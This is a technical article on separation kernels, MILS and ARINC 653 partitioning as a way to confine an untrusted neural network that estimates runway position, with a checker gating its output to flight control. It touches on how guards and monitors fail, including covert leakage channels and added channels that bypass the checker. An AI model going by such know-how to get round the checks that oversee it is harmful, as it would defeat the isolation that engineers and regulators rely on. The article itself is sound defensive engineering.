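# Separation kernels, MILS and ARINC 653 partitioning as ways to isolate untrusted AI components

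## Shared aircraft computers and the terms used to describe them

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that lets several programs share one computer while confining each to its own portion of memory, devices and processor time. Aircraft makers use such kernels to run critical and unimportant functions on the same processor. ARINC 653 is the avionics standard for dividing a computer in this way. MILS (originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security) is a method of building secure systems from isolated components. Both depend on separation kernels. The same isolation may be a way to host software whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, such as a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images.

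### One computer per function

Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function its own computer, which engineers call a federated arrangement. The autopilot, flight management, the cockpit displays and the yaw damper, which steadies the aircraft's nose from side to side, each had one. These computers exchanged sensor readings and control data and little else. A programming error in the flight-management computer could stop that computer or make it send bad data, but it could not overwrite the autopilot's memory or use up its processor time, because no connection gave access to either. The autopilot's designers only had to plan for bad data on a known input. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes this containment of faults as a by-product of the arrangement.

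Physical separation was expensive because every function needed its own hardware, space, power, cooling and maintenance. Most functions needed several sets, since critical functions run on replicated machines, typically four or more for primary flight control, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. Rushby put the total at as many as 50 processors across the major functions of a large airliner. Despite this redundancy, a single faulty processor could be enough to prevent takeoff, because each machine belonged to one function and healthy machines elsewhere could not take over its work.

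Rushby also argued that the separation itself created a safety problem. The autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch, but a change in either thrust or pitch affects the other. Because nothing coordinated the two systems, each kept disturbing the other's control, most noticeably in turbulence.

### What sharing saves and what it gives up

Integrated modular avionics replaces the specialised boxes with a few types of general-purpose computer on a fast data network, and each computer hosts several functions. Fewer boxes and less wiring reduce weight and therefore fuel consumption, busier processors waste less power, and airlines stock fewer kinds of replacement unit. *A Survey of Time and Space Partitioning for Space Avionics* (Bredereke, 2016) reports that the Airbus A380 has up to 30 computing modules of eight types, hosting 21 functions from ten suppliers. The Boeing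 787 uses the same approach. *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel* (Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes, 2026) still gives weight, power and maintenance as the reasons for the change.

Sharing a computer removes the physical separation between functions. A faulty function can keep the processor from the others, overwrite their data, or send commands to their actuators. The others can do almost nothing to stop it, because their defences run on the same corrupted machine. If a minor program can make a critical one fail, the minor program must also be certified to the critical one's standard, which removes much of the saving from sharing. The runway network, for example, would have to meet the rules for flight controls if it shared an unprotected computer with them.

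Partitioning uses hardware and software to restore the isolation that is lost when programs share a computer. Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" under which a partitioned system must contain faults as well as an idealised system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and every communication between partitions has its own line. He also gave a version that is more useful to people who write software for a partition, which requires that software in other partitions not affect the behaviour or performance of theirs. If this requirement is met, a supplier can test its program on the real computer with the other partitions empty and expect the same behaviour once they are filled.

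Rushby acknowledged that the second version needs a qualification, because partitions usually exchange data on purpose. An autopilot that receives a runway position is supposed to respond to it. If the network sends a wrong position over a permitted channel, partitioning will not stop it from reaching the autopilot. Partitioning also does not keep a function running when its processor fails, which requires replicated hardware.

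### Kernels, partitions and the trusted computing base

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and determines what every other program may access. On a Linux server, for example, a program must send a request to the kernel to read a file, and the kernel checks the request and operates the disk.

The kernel controls access to memory with hardware called the memory management unit. The processor has at least two modes. In user mode, where ordinary programs run, the unit checks or translates every memory address using tables that only the kernel can change. If the runway network tries to write to an address that belongs to the autopilot, the hardware finds no entry in the network's tables that permits the write, so it blocks the write and hands control to the kernel. When the network's turn on the processor ends, the kernel saves the contents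 of the registers (the processor's small internal stores), loads the next program's registers and memory tables, and lets that program resume where it left off.

A partition is a program, or group of programs, confined to its own fixed share of memory, devices and processor time. The runway network's partition might have two gigabytes of memory, the camera, and 20 milliseconds of processor time out of every 100. Partitioning does not protect programs in the same partition from one another.

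A separation kernel isolates partitions and lets them communicate only over channels that the designer has fixed. PikeOS and VxWorks 653 are commercial examples. Rushby introduced the concept in 1981 so that engineers could verify the kernel separately from the programs running on it. A general-purpose kernel such as Linux also contains device drivers, file systems and network code, and it starts programs and allocates memory on request. A separation kernel leaves drivers and file systems to software in the partitions, and avionics separation kernels fix each partition's resources before the system starts. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, compared twenty implementations and found that all those with a known size had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions. The small size makes it feasible to prove mathematically that a separation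 kernel is correct.

A hypervisor gives each partition a virtual computer that can run a complete operating system. Cloud companies use hypervisors to run one customer's Windows and another's Linux on the same server. An aircraft designer might use one to run the runway network on Linux, with the software libraries it expects, next to a small real-time operating system for the autopilot. A separation kernel may instead offer programs its own interface, without imitating a computer, provided that it keeps the partitions isolated. According to Bredereke, all applications on a separation kernel therefore have to use the same operating system, while each partition on a hypervisor can run a different one.

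The imitation is never perfect, because a hypervisor cannot hide the time when other partitions are running. Bredereke describes a guest operating system whose clock ticked more often than its partition got a turn to run, so the engineers had to deliver the accumulated ticks at the start of each turn.

These terms are used inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues extend "separation kernel" to hypervisors built for embedded systems and treat small size as characteristic of separation kernels. Bredereke suspects that separation kernels usually take more effort to verify than hypervisors because they tend to include communication and perhaps multithreading. A product's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much of the product has to be correct.

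The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" here means that the protection depends on a component, whether or not it is trustworthy. On the shared computer, the base includes the processor, the memory management unit, the kernel and the tables that set each partition's share. For isolation, the runway network is outside the base. Hardware is included because a hardware fault can break isolation. Rushby pointed out that one flipped bit in an address-translation register could repeatedly send a partition's memory accesses into another partition's memory.

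### Failure categories and assurance levels

Regulators decide how much evidence a system needs based on the harm its failure could cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions into five categories and sets a target average probability per flight hour for each. The categories, effects and targets below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The software levels and the number of objectives for each come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells software-verification tools.

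| Failure category | Effect | Target probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
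| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the strictest figure is derived. The goal is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours, and a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the goal among these conditions allows each to occur at most once in a billion hours.

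Engineers calculate such figures by combining the probabilities of separate failures. In one FAA example, a component has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed, and a second failure, which occurs at a rate of one per million hours, then causes a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion per hour. This is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure. No single failure may be catastrophic, however rare. Programs on a shared computer can therefore count as independent only if something stops a fault in one from reaching another, so partitioning is part of the safety calculation.

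The targets apply to conditions of the aircraft, and nobody measures a program against them directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Testing every state of a complex system is also impractical because there are too many. Regulators instead accept development assurance, which means planned checks on the requirements, design and code, with more rigour where the possible harm is greater. The letters A to E indicate how rigorous the checks must be.

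DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, lists what developers must show at each level. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance, but not the only one. The standard does not prescribe a development method. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, reports meeting the Level A objectives with Scrum, an iterative method better known in commercial software. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument that the standard leaves implicit. Even at Level D, developers must show that the software's requirements satisfy those of the whole system and trace back to them, that the compiled program meets its requirements and handles abnormal conditions on the actual target computer, and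 that any partitioning holds. Level C adds detailed requirements and the software's architecture, and Levels B and A require more checking by people who did not do the original work. DO-178C contains no safety analysis of its own. It relies on a separate process to supply sound requirements, so a program can pass every check and still do harm if those requirements were wrong. Neural networks fit poorly into this scheme because they learn their behaviour from examples.

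The partitioning software must meet at least the level of the most critical program it hosts. For example, a kernel that separates the runway network from Level A flight controls must also be Level A.

### Safety and security

Avionics engineers want partitioning for safety, so that a fault in one partition can't spread to another, while security engineers want it for secrecy, so that information passes between partitions only over permitted channels. The concept began in security with Rushby's 1981 paper, and avionics engineers adopted it in the 1990s, when shared computers gained acceptance.

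Both groups arrived at similar kernels because faults and secrets spread between partitions in the same ways. A buffer overflow that corrupts the autopilot and a spy program that copies a classified message both need access to memory outside their own partition, and one set of tables can block them. Processor time and devices need similar control. Each group also has to convince an outside evaluator that the mechanism works, which favours a small kernel with a fixed allocation of resources.

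Safety and security requirements sometimes differ. Some aircraft systems restart each partition from a standard state every time it runs. Rushby noted that the kernel may then leave some registers "dirty", with the previous partition's values still in them, as long as the next program makes no assumptions about their contents. This doesn't compromise safety, but it is unacceptable for security because the leftover values carry information. Similarly, Bredereke reports that the Leon2, a processor for spacecraft, can stop a partition from writing to another's memory but not from reading it, which makes the chip unsuitable where secrecy matters.

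Safety is the main concern with the runway network. Nobody can guarantee how it will respond to an image unlike any in its training data, but on modern aircraft it is cheaper to run it on a computer that other functions already use. The aim is to give the network access to a camera, some memory and a share of the processor's time, while preventing it from affecting anything else on the computer.

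## Dividing the system into components and permitted channels

Before a kernel can confine the runway network, a designer has to decide which parts of the system get their own partitions and which partitions may exchange data. The method for deciding this comes from computer security, where it replaced an earlier approach in which the kernel itself enforced the rules about who could see what.

### Security kernels and their exceptions

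In 1972 a US advisory group, the Anderson Panel, recommended a mechanism that would check every access a program makes to data. Programs must not be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough to analyse completely. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong et al., 2008) traces almost all later work on computer security to the panel's report. Engineers implemented the idea as a security kernel, which gathered an operating system's security functions in one place. If they could prove the kernel secure, no other software would matter for security.

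Military security kernels enforced one policy, multilevel security, on the whole computer. A program could read files at or below its own classification and write files at or above it. The write rule stopped a program from copying a secret file into an unclassified one.

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) argued that useful systems could not keep to such a policy. His first example was the print spooler, the program that queues documents for a shared printer. If the spooler and its queue both have the highest classification, users with lower clearance can't look at their own queued documents, even to see whether they have printed. Designers therefore left each queued file at its owner's level and ran the spooler at the highest level so that it could read them all. But the spooler then could not delete a file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing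 to a lower level, so the designers had to let it break the rule.

Security engineers called a program with this kind of exemption a trusted process. KSOS, a secure operating system of the period, had trusted processes for printing, backups and part of its network connection. A proof about the kernel did not show that these programs used their privileges properly, so evaluators had to verify them too. But evaluators had no statement of what to prove, because these programs were allowed to break the policy that applied to the rest of the system. Rushby concluded that there was no real justification for calling such systems verified.

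The ACCAT Guard, a harder case, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, but a human officer had to read each message going down and decide whether to release it. The builders used the KSOS kernel, which allowed only upward flow. Trusted processes that bypassed the kernel therefore handled all the downward messages, which were the ones that needed control. Rushby quoted another researcher's finding that verifying these processes took far more resources than planned.

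He blamed the use of a single policy for every component. A secure printing service, for example, must put the correct classification on each cover page and keep one user's pages out of another's document. Those requirements are specific to printing, so general rules about reading and writing can't express them.

### A separate machine for each component

Rushby's solution was to start the design as if every component had its own computer. In his example, each user has an isolated machine with a private line to a shared file server, and no lines connect the users' machines. Only the file server has to enforce the multilevel policy. It runs a single program, which engineers can verify against requirements written for file servers.

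More private lines can connect a printer server to the system. If the printer server needs to delete queued files at every level, the file server can offer deletion as a specific service to it alone. Engineers can work out the consequences of that service much more easily than those of a general exemption.

Rushby anticipated the objection that the components depend on one another and so can't be studied separately. The printer server needs the file server, and both rely on a login service to tell them each user's clearance. He replied that a system built around a security kernel has the same dependencies, but they are harder to see. This is a good reason to prefer his design, but someone still has to show that meeting the separate requirements makes the whole system secure.

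### The encryption device

Rushby's main example was a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts the data in the packets the computer sends. Each packet has a header that gives the destination and a body that holds the message. The device must encrypt the body but leave the header readable so that the network can deliver the packet.

The design has a "red" component on the computer's side and a "black" component on the network's side. Red receives packets and separates their headers from their bodies. It sends the bodies to black through an encryption unit and the headers through a bypass, which does not encrypt them. Black reassembles the packets and transmits them.

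User data must never reach the network unencrypted. The main threat to this requirement is red, which handles every message in readable form and legitimately sends headers over the bypass. A programming error or malicious code in red could put message text where a header belongs.

Rushby judged red's software too large and complex to verify, so he relied on the layout to contain it. Red has only two paths towards the network. The encryption unit encrypts everything on one of them. On the other, Rushby placed a censor, a small program that checks whether each item looks like a legitimate header. Because the encryption unit is trusted hardware, the censor is the only software in the device that performs a security-critical task. The argument for the device's security does not depend on what software red contains.

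The same reasoning applies more strongly to the runway network, because engineers do not even have a complete specification of the correct output for every possible image.

The censor cannot stop every leak. Malicious code in red could send ones and zeros by choosing between two valid destinations, and every header would look legitimate. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce such leakage to an acceptable rate. That rate depends on the secret, because a channel far too slow for video could still leak a password in seconds.

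Multilevel security cannot describe this design because, as Boettcher and colleagues point out, its permissions are transitive. If red may send to the bypass and the bypass may send to black, then red may send to black directly. The encryption device is secure only if that direct path does not exist.

### Putting the machines back on one processor

Building every component as a separate computer is usually too expensive. Rushby therefore brought back the kernel for a different job, reproducing the separate machines and their connecting lines on one processor. He called it a separation kernel. The components should be unable to tell the shared processor from the separate machines.

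A separation kernel contains no rules about classifications or encryption. The censor needs no special privileges, because it only reads from one line and writes to another. Engineers can therefore verify the censor as if it ran on its own computer, and verify the kernel without knowing what the censor does. Rushby proposed verifying the kernel with a method called proof of separability.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, had already built a kernel of this kind for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The Secure User Environment, or SUE, occupied about 5,000 words of memory, or roughly 10 kilobytes, including its data. Its designers kept it small by leaving out most of what a kernel normally does:

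- **Memory allocation.** Each partition had a fixed area of memory for as long as the system ran.
- **Scheduling.** A partition kept the processor until it chose to give it up, and the next one in a fixed rotation then ran.
- **Device handling.** Each device belonged permanently to one partition, which operated the device itself. The kernel only forwarded interrupts, the signals with which devices request attention.
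- **Direct memory access.** This feature lets a device copy data to and from memory without involving the processor. The designers banned it, because such copies avoid the memory management unit.

Two of these choices would not suit an aircraft. Without scheduling, one faulty program can stop all the others by never giving up the processor. Rushby accepted this because the whole machine served a single function and a stalled encryption device leaks nothing. An autopilot must get processor time whatever the runway network does, so an avionics kernel has to be able to interrupt a running program.

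The ban on direct memory access is also impractical for a camera that delivers many large images a second. Modern computers can include an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the memory that a device can reach. *MILS Architecture* (Blasum, Tverdyshev and colleagues, 2013), a report for the European research project EURO-MILS, explains that without an IOMMU, the device can bypass the kernel, so the software that operates it becomes part of the separation mechanism and has to be correct. On a computer with no IOMMU, the camera's driver would therefore belong to the trusted computing base.

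A separation kernel is one of four ways to keep components apart that Rushby and Randell list in *A Distributed Secure System*. The others are using separate hardware, running components on the same hardware at different times and erasing it in between, and encrypting data that travels over shared lines. One system can combine these methods. For instance, the encryption unit can remain a separate device while red, black and the bypass share a processor.

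### How MILS develops the idea

According to Boettcher and colleagues, separation kernels were used mainly in cryptographic equipment until the late 1990s. Faster hardware and better kernels then allowed tens or hundreds of thousands of switches between partitions each second, which made it practical to divide larger systems into many parts. Designers also noticed that many applications needed to process several classifications at once with little interaction between them, and this requirement gave MILS its original name.

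*High-Assurance Security/Safety on HPEC Systems* (Vanfleet and Beckwith, 2004), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a software supplier, says MILS aims to greatly reduce the amount of security-critical code and to examine what remains much more closely. By 2006, MILS was a requirement for the F-22 and F-35 fighters, according to *MILS Operating Systems* (Careless, 2006).

#### Three layers

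Early accounts describe MILS as three layers. The hardware and the separation kernel form the lowest. Middleware sits above them and provides shared services, such as file storage and networking, from its own partitions. The applications run on top. Rushby's *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984) had already proposed a similar structure and used an imaginary office to explain why shared services usually have to be trusted.

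A designer who gives two partitions a common service also gives them a possible channel. Suppose an office lets clerks with Secret clearance request folders from an unclassified vault, where a filing clerk finds them. A Secret clerk asks in turn for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. Read as letters of the alphabet, the numbers spell ENIGMA. The filing clerk can now write that word in an unclassified folder, although the Secret clerk only asked to read. A shared file service could pass information between partitions in the same way.

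#### Two levels

Later accounts divide the work into two levels. At the first level, designers draw a policy architecture, which is a diagram of components and the one-way channels between them. They assume that adding components has no drawbacks and aim to make the trusted ones as simple as possible. At the second level, they decide which components will share processors, networks or storage, and choose mechanisms to keep them separate. DeLong, Hanz and Rushby (2009), in *An Application of the MILS Approach To Secure Information Sharing*, regard the two accounts as compatible because the layers describe how designers build a system and the levels describe its logic.

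The two-level form returns to the problem that Rushby left open in 1981, of showing that the separate requirements add up. Boettcher and colleagues divide the evidence into four parts:

1. Each trusted component enforces its own policy.
2. Those policies, combined with the diagram, produce the policy required of the whole system.
3. Each mechanism for sharing hardware, such as the kernel, keeps its users separate.
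4. Those mechanisms together reproduce the diagram.

They propose that suppliers provide the first and third parts with their products, and that the company assembling the system provide the second and fourth. A kernel supplier could then sell the same evidence to many customers. None of the four parts requires evidence about an untrusted component.

Rushby (2008), in *Separation and Integration in MILS*, acknowledged that most regulators evaluate only complete systems, because the most dangerous failures often come from interactions between components that each work correctly. He argued that MILS gives evaluators fewer interactions to consider because it removes every interaction not shown in the diagram. This helps only if the diagram is right and the kernel blocks everything else. He also noted that the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, did not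 sanction combining evidence in this way.

#### What an arrow permits

Each arrow in the diagram represents a channel. In Rushby's 2008 account, each channel has a port, a small area of memory that the sender can write and the receiver can only read. The receiver has no access to the rest of the sender's memory. If black could read all of the bypass's memory, it could read data from red that the censor had not yet checked.

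A sender on a one-way channel may need a signal showing whether the receiver is ready. A return channel for that signal can leak information, so it may need its own guard. Rushby pointed out that a stream of sensor readings can often do without a return channel. If each reading is complete in itself, the receiver can take the newest and ignore any that it missed. This doesn't work if each reading gives only the change since the last one, because a lost reading makes every later value wrong.

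#### Where to put a guard

DeLong and colleagues compared two positions for a guard in a military training system. A pod on each aircraft runs software that combines sensor data with simulated weapons, then shares the results by radio with other aircraft. Some of those aircraft belong to allies who are not allowed to see everything.

The first design put a guard after the training software on each of four radio channels to remove or blur sensitive details. Because the software merged data from several sensors, a guard could not determine which of them had contributed to an aircraft's reported position, and the detection itself might reveal a secret capability. The design would work only if evaluators could trust the internal workings of the training software, which had many hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

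The second design put the guards before the training software and ran a separate copy of that software for each channel. Each copy received only data that its audience was allowed to see, so no copy needed to be trusted. The guards still relied on the aircraft's flight program to label its data correctly. DeLong and colleagues thought this reasonable because that program is stable and already undergoes rigorous testing.

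The checker in the runway system has to come after the neural network, which is the position that failed here for secrecy. It can work in the runway system because the accuracy of a runway position can be tested against another measurement. Whether information is secret can depend on where it came from, and an output may not reveal that. A checker in the same place would therefore be much less useful for preventing the network from leaking information from the camera images.

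### NEAT and the lack of a standard

MILS engineers summarise what they require of a mechanism that enforces policy with the acronym NEAT. Applied to the checker, the four requirements are:

- **Non-bypassable.** No path leads around the checker.
- **Evaluatable.** The checker is small and simple enough for a convincing demonstration that it is correct. Kleidermacher and Wolf, in *MILS Virtualization for Integrated Modular Avionics*, who worked for the kernel supplier Green Hills Software, put the limit for the most demanding evaluations at around 5,000 lines of code.
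- **Always invoked.** The checker examines every position, including those that follow a long run of good ones.
- **Tamperproof.** No unauthorised program can change the checker or its settings, such as the largest disagreement it will accept.

The kernel helps with all of these except the second by keeping other programs out of the checker's memory and blocking any route around the checker. The checker's designers are responsible for keeping it simple and making it examine every message.

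NEAT is a set of goals, and engineers can disagree about whether a product meets them. Blasum and colleagues observed in 2013 that suppliers had claimed MILS compliance since the mid-2000s, although MILS had neither a standard nor a formal definition. The closest thing to a standard had been a US protection profile, a published set of security requirements for one type of product. Green Hills had its Integrity kernel certified against the profile, but the NSA withdrew the profile in 2011. The agency said it would concentrate on particular government systems, and related guidance judged ordinary desktop computers too complex for that kind of certification.

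A later European project, certMILS, wrote a replacement, the *Base MILS Platform Protection profile*, but suppliers don't have to use it. ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, lists the protection profile of one recently certified kernel as "None" in *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel CC 1.0.2* (2026). Someone choosing a kernel for the runway system therefore can't rely on the MILS label alone and has to read what the evaluators of each product examined.

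### The runway system as a diagram

*Security Architecture Template* (Tverdyshev, Caracuel and colleagues) provides a form for describing a MILS system. The designer lists each partition, the resources that belong to it alone, its interfaces and anything it shares with others. The kernel denies any communication that the designer has not configured. One of the typical uses the paper gives is adding a new, less trusted function to a highly trusted existing system. Adding a runway network to an aircraft is an example of this.

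The property to protect is that flight control never receives a runway position from the neural network unless the checker has accepted it. The system has six components. The camera supplies images to the neural network. An independent source, such as a satellite-navigation receiver, measures the aircraft's position without using the camera. The checker compares the network's estimate with that measurement, flight control steers the aircraft, and the maintenance log keeps records for engineers on the ground. These are the permitted channels, all of them one-way:

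| From | To | What the channel carries |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Neural network | Images |
| Neural network | Checker | Estimated position |
| Independent position source | Checker | Measured position |
| Checker | Flight control | An accepted position, or a notice that none is available |
| Neural network | Maintenance log | Estimates and selected images, for diagnosing errors |
| Checker | Maintenance log | Each decision and the two positions compared |

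Six components could have 30 one-way channels between them, but the diagram permits only six of these. No channel runs from the network to flight control or to the independent source, and none leaves the log.

The protected property depends on the following components:

- **The checker** must pass on only those network positions that meet its acceptance rule.
- **The independent position source** must be accurate within a known error. It must also be unlikely to fail at the same time and in the same way as the network, or the comparison proves little.
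- **The kernel, the hardware and the configuration tables** must provide these six channels and no others.

Flight control is also trusted, but for a different property. It must fly the aircraft safely, including when the checker reports that no position is available.

The camera and the neural network are untrusted. Dirt on the lens or an unfamiliar runway may produce a bad estimate, but the estimate can only go to the checker and the log. If the network stops, the aircraft loses a useful function, but the protected property still holds. Like the censor, the checker limits what gets through but doesn't make it harmless in every case. It can accept a wrong estimate that is close enough to the independent measurement, so flight control has to tolerate errors up to the size the checker allows.

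The log does not need to be trusted for flight, because no other component reads from it. An accident investigator would need to trust its records, and their accuracy would require separate evidence. The network and the checker write to separate ports so that the network cannot overwrite the checker's records.

None of the channels needs a return path, because each new position replaces the last. The sender has to timestamp each position, or the checker could keep reading an old estimate from the port after the network had stopped.

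At the second level of design, the network, the checker, flight control and the log can each have a partition on the same computer. The camera belongs to the network's partition, and an IOMMU confines the camera's memory access. The position receiver stays on separate hardware, and its driver has its own partition. The driver is a trusted component because an error in it could corrupt the measurement the checker relies on.

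### How one extra channel undoes the design

Suppose an engineer finds that the checker adds a few milliseconds of delay and, to avoid this, configures a direct channel from the neural network to flight control. The kernel provides the new channel as configured, and any proof that the kernel is correct remains valid. The checker still works, but flight control can now receive positions that the checker has rejected or never received.

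The network is now a trusted component, because its failure can break the protected property. It would need the same assurance as flight control, which the design was meant to avoid. The engineer might reply that flight control can treat the position it receives directly as advice and check it before use. Flight control would then contain a second checker, which evaluators would have to find and examine inside a much larger program.

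Other channels are harmful in less obvious ways. A designer might let the network send its estimate to the satellite receiver to help the receiver recover after losing its signal. The two positions could then agree because both came from the network, and the checker would accept the network's estimate even if it was wrong.

Another designer might let flight control read the last known position from the maintenance log after a restart. The log already receives estimates from the network, so the new channel completes a path from the network through the log to flight control, even though each channel seems reasonable on its own.

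Reviewers therefore have to follow whole paths through the diagram. They can erase the checker and look for any remaining route from the network to flight control, then restore it and look for any route from the network to the independent source. The diagram with the original six channels passes both tests. Adding either the direct channel or the log channel makes it fail the first test, and adding the channel to the receiver makes it fail the second. Engineers can apply the same tests to a team of language-model agents once they have drawn its components and permitted channels.

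## Deciding what certification the AI component needs

Once a designer has laid out the components and channels, someone has to decide how much evidence each component needs. For ordinary software, an assurance level from A to E determines which objectives the component must meet. This is harder for a neural network, which can't meet some of those objectives in the usual way. Partitioning can keep a critical component on the same hardware from raising the network's level, but it doesn't make the network easier to verify at the level it is assigned.

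### The credit that partitioning earns

Suppose the runway network only draws a symbol on a cockpit display, where a mistake would be a minor nuisance. It would need Level D on its own computer, but Level A on an unpartitioned computer shared with a Level A autopilot. Partitioning the shared computer brings the network back to Level D, which has 26 objectives instead of Level A's 71. Engineers call this certification credit, meaning that evidence about the kernel reduces what a regulator asks about the network.

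In return, the kernel has to meet Level A, and developers have to show that the partitions stay isolated on the actual computer. That effort is worthwhile when many programs share the kernel, or when one of them, like the runway network, could never reach Level A by itself.

Partitioning can also reduce repeat verification when software changes. Engineers will probably retrain the network as they collect images from more airports, and retraining can change all of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Without partitioning, they would have to verify the autopilot again each time, because each new version could disturb it in a new way. Partitioning lets them analyse what the change affects instead. If the new network fits the same memory, processor time and channels, the evidence for the autopilot remains valid. If it needs 30 milliseconds in every 100 instead of 20, engineers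 have to find the extra time in the schedule and may need to re-examine other partitions.

### Why regulators certify whole aircraft

It would be convenient to go further and certify the network once for use in any aircraft. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) examines why regulators had no established way to do this and instead approved each aircraft as a whole.

His example was Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, a tyre interacts with the rest of the aircraft through the load it carries and the heat it gives off after the wheels retract. An engineer could list those interactions and test a tyre against them. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, which a list of normal interactions would not include. The same tyre might not pose that hazard on an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, so engineers have to examine the tyre on the particular aircraft, as they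 do when certifying the whole aircraft.

Nobody can judge the program that controls a thrust reverser, for example, without considering what the reverser does to the aircraft. Rushby therefore settled for a narrower aim. Engineers would still examine each program in its aircraft, but they would replace the other programs on the shared computer with assumptions about them. The engine controller's developers make assumptions about the thrust reverser's program, which the reverser's developers must show are true, and vice versa. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It is circular and can go wrong if done carelessly, but Rushby pointed to a version he had proved sound with a computer-checked proof.

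Certification also covers what happens when components fail, so the assumptions have to include failed components. A failed program might access its neighbours' memory, but partitioning prevents this. Rushby wrote that, with partitioning, a faulty component can affect a healthy one only by supplying faulty data or by doing its own job incorrectly. Developers can then list a manageable set of failures at each channel and show that their component stays safe under all of them. They also have to rule out a domino effect, in which one component's reduced service makes a second component reduce its own, which then degrades the first further.

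For the runway system, the checker's developers should assume nothing about the network. It may send a wrong position, a stale one or none, and the checker must still behave correctly. The developers of flight control can assume that the checker normally supplies positions within a stated error and otherwise reports that none is available. If flight control can continue safely after such a report, this part of the argument requires no guarantees about the network.

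That conclusion depends on the aircraft. If an aircraft landing in fog has no other source of position, losing the network during the landing could be dangerous, so someone has to guarantee that it keeps working.

### Staged acceptance under DO-297

When Rushby wrote, a joint US and European committee was working out how aircraft makers, integrators and suppliers could pass certification credit to one another. RTCA published the resulting guidance for integrated modular avionics, DO-297, in 2005. It divides the work into six tasks so a regulator can accept evidence in stages.

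| Task | Usual lead | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a module | Platform supplier | The computer and its kernel, with evidence that partitions hold |
| Accept an application | Application supplier | The checker, tested in its partition on that computer |
| Accept the integrated system | System integrator | All the partitions together, with the final configuration tables |
| Integrate with the aircraft | Aircraft manufacturer | The computer connected to the real camera, receiver and controls |
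| Change a module or application | Whoever makes the change | A retrained network |
| Reuse a module or application | Whoever reuses it | The same computer in another type of aircraft |

The division of roles matters because each company knows different things. The kernel supplier can show that the kernel keeps partitions isolated within stated limits, but does not know what will run in them. The network's supplier knows how much memory and time the network needs. The integrator checks that the needs of all the partitions can be met together and that the configuration permits only the intended channels.

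Acceptance at any of the early stages means that the regulator won't ask for the same evidence again if the next company respects the conditions of the acceptance. It doesn't give permission to fly. The aircraft manufacturer still has to show that the whole aircraft is safe, so DO-297 doesn't solve Rushby's Concorde problem. An integrator can't conclude from an accepted kernel and an accepted network that the combination is safe for landing.

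### The level follows from the use

A component's assurance level depends on what its failure could do to the aircraft. The same network, in the same partition, with the same memory and processor time, can therefore need very different levels.

| Use of the network's position | Plausible effect of a wrong position | Category | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only: a symbol beside the certified landing instruments | The pilot notices a mismatch and ignores the symbol | Minor | D |
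| Advice: an instruction to correct course or abandon the landing | The pilot may follow bad advice near the ground before noticing the error | Major | C |
| Input to flight control | The aircraft steers itself off the runway | Catastrophic | A |

These categories are illustrative, and a hazard assessment of a real aircraft could change them. Level D is appropriate for the display only while the pilot has a better source of information. In fog, with no other guidance, a convincing but wrong symbol could be as dangerous as a wrong command.

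*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, an early case study by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, applies the same reasoning to three hypothetical products built around a network that reads runway and taxiway signs. A version that reads signs aloud to the pilot would need Level D. A version that warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign, then brakes if the pilot does not react, would need Level C, partly because the pilot can override it. A version that steers a pilotless aircraft would need Level B or A, depending on the aircraft type.

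A pilot's ability to override the system does not always lower the required assurance level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown, and treats their failure as potentially catastrophic with or without a human supervisor. The difference from the taxiing example is plausible, since an aircraft that has just landed is moving much faster and the pilot has less time to react.

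Isolation can't lower any of these levels. If the network wrongly reports to flight control that the aircraft is ten metres left of the centreline, the kernel delivers the message as configured.

ARP4754A, SAE's standard for developing aircraft systems, allows a component to have a lower level if another component must also fail before anyone is hurt. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent components, the designer may develop one to Level A and the second to a level as low as C, provided that an error in that second component alone would not cause harm serious enough to require a higher level. In the runway system, the two components would be the checker and the network.

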